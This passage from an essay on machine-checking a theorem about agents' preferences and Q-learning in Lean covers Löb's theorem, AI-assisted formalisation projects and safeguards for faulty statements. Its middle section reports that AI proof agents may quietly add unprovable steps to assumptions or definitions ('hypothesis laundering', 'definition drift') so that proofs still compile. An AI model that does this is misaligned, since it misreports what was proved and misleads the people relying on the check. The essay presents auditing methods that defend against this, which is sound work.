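$$\text{if } T \text{ proves "if } T \text{ proves } \varphi \text{, then } \varphi\text{", then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

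If $T$ allowed the step for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are sound.

The old version can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if $T$ proves that the weaker system is sound. That successor can then approve only a successor with a still weaker system. With a sequence of a hundred systems, each of which proves the next one sound, the agent can approve at most a hundred updates.

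Attempts to give successors more trust can fail in the opposite way. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. The agent proves that its successor will make sure of this, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar describe a partial solution in the proof assistant HOL4. They add a strong assumption that very large infinite sets exist, which lets HOL4 go from "this statement is provable in HOL" to the statement itself. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system with the extra assumption is stronger than the one in which the statement is provable.

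None of this undermines the joining theorem. A Q-learner changes its estimates but never its update rule, and the proof about it is carried out in Lean. A shield also avoids the problem, because it checks each action with an inequality, without relying on the software that proposed the action. The obstacle matters for an agent that permanently approves a successor based on proofs the successor has yet to find.

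### Proofs have become cheap

Zhang wrote the Q-learning proof in three months of part-time work, starting with no knowledge of Lean. Zhang used AI models as a tutor and search engine, and they proved some small lemmas. In November 2025, Zhang said that AI could not have done the project alone or with little help. Models were mostly good at proving statements already written in Lean, and Zhang thought they could neither translate theorems reliably nor design a framework that others could extend. Even the Gauss agent, which had just finished formalizing the strong prime number theorem, had worked from an 83-page plan written by humans, parts of which spelled out lemmas as trivial as the fact that a positive number equals its own absolute value.

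A project on statistical learning theory from about the same time had a similar division of labour. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, produced about 30,000 lines of Lean with Claude Code in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. The humans designed the proofs and the AI carried them out. (This is a different Zhang.)

AI agents have also completed much larger projects. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Gloeckle and colleagues, in which thousands of agents formalised a textbook on algebraic combinatorics. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a long AI-generated argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a Lean version of it. In Ilin's archive of Lean proofs, the project on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations contains 48,626 declarations,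 such as definitions and lemmas.

The joining theorem is tiny by comparison. Its proof uses known mathematics, much of it already machine-checked somewhere, and AI agents could probably write it with little human help. Zhang's answer is out of date as a judgement about proving.

The other half of that answer, about translating statements, has held up better. Checking a statement is sometimes easy. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers and powers, so almost anyone can tell whether a Lean version is right. On the Lean project's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, where Axiom Prover leads with 264 solved, entrants are given the formal statement and have to supply the proof. The joining theorem's statement is harder to check because it depends on definitions of lotteries, preference axioms, histories, policies, MDPs, learners and optimality. If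 any of these definitions is wrong, the proof may still go through, or even become easier.

### Checking what the theorem says

The easiest safeguard is to give every definition an example that a broken version of it would exclude. For instance, an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries is useless as a test because it satisfies Li's faulty continuity axiom.

The machine would be a sufficient example for the joining theorem. Lean would check that an owner who ranks histories by discounted reward satisfies all the preference axioms, and that a coin-tossing learner satisfies all of Zhang's conditions. This would prove that the theorem applies to at least one interesting case. Examples can also show that two similar definitions differ. Murjani and Patel define equivalence between models in two ways, over all histories or only over those that a given policy can produce, and the agent that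 always waits is an example where the two definitions give different results.

Named assumptions, like the "bridges" of Li and colleagues, are the second safeguard, but Wei and colleagues warn that AI agents can misuse them. An agent that can't prove a step may quietly add it to the theorem's assumptions or to a definition, which they call hypothesis laundering and definition drift, respectively. The code still compiles and contains no `sorry`. Humans do this too. For example, Li and colleagues' structure for safe exploration included the conclusion of its own lemma.

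Wei and colleagues give one AI agent the job of auditing assumptions. For each assumption of a main theorem and each field of a definition, this auditor must do one of four things:

- quote the passage of the textbook that states it;
- show that the textbook implies it;
- explain why Lean needs it for technical reasons;
- reject it.

The auditor checks the first draft of a theorem before anyone proves it, and again whenever a merge changes a statement. If another agent gets stuck and asks for an extra assumption, the request goes to the auditor first. If an agent suspects that a lemma is false, a second specialist looks for a counterexample. Wei and colleagues used this system to produce five main theorems of asymptotic statistics and a library of supporting results. The proofs pass the axiom audit, and people also reviewed them.

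The method can't catch a mistake in the source, so a faithful translation of Li's continuity axiom would pass despite repeating the original's fault. There is also no textbook to quote for the joining theorem, at least until someone writes it out on paper.

Axiom audits are the easiest safeguard to automate. AI agents maintain Ilin's archive, Lean Pool, which accepts only projects with no gaps and no declared axioms beyond the three standard ones. It holds 211 projects with 3.2 million lines of Lean. AI wrote the proofs in 102 of them, humans in 70, and both contributed to the rest. (AI also wrote nearly all of the paper about the archive, as Ilin discloses.)

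Lean Pool has used AI reviewers to judge whether statements match the results they are meant to formalise. The reviewers found mismatched statements and incomplete results but approved most submissions, and nobody has measured how often they were right. At standard prices, the estimated median cost of a review rose from $0.20 at first to $89 under a later system. The service has since paused.

A connected proof would also need the kind of maintenance that Lean Pool provides. When the archive moved from one version of Lean to the next, as many as 100 of its 143 projects stopped compiling until agents repaired them. Separate groups usually write proofs for different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so anyone joining the proofs must first get them to compile together.

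The remaining safeguard is to ask the author what the theorem is supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that helps authors turn their papers into Lean. AI agents first review each statement in ordinary mathematical language. If a statement is ambiguous and the context doesn't resolve it, the tool stops and asks the author. It also needs the author's consent before substantially changing a main result. The tool uses models from two companies so that the model that wrote the code isn't the only one doing the final review.

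Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, 15 of the 29 results needed revision. In another, on the effects of treatments in extreme events, five of the seven did. That paper's main formula relied on the assumption that treatment was as good as random among people with the same measured characteristics, but the proof needed this to hold among people who also had the same unmeasured noise. The reviewing agent constructed a case in which the formula gives 3/2 but the true effect is 3/4. The authors accepted a weaker theorem, and Lean now has proofs of all seven revised results. The tool also recorded 94 places where it had to choose a reading that the text left implicit.

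These numbers come from papers that their authors had already proofread, and those authors were available to answer questions. No single author can settle every ambiguity in the joining theorem, because it combines work by economists, reinforcement-learning researchers and Isabelle experts. Bowling and colleagues would have to confirm that the histories in the theorem are the ones they meant, and Zhang would have to confirm that the learner is still Q-learning.
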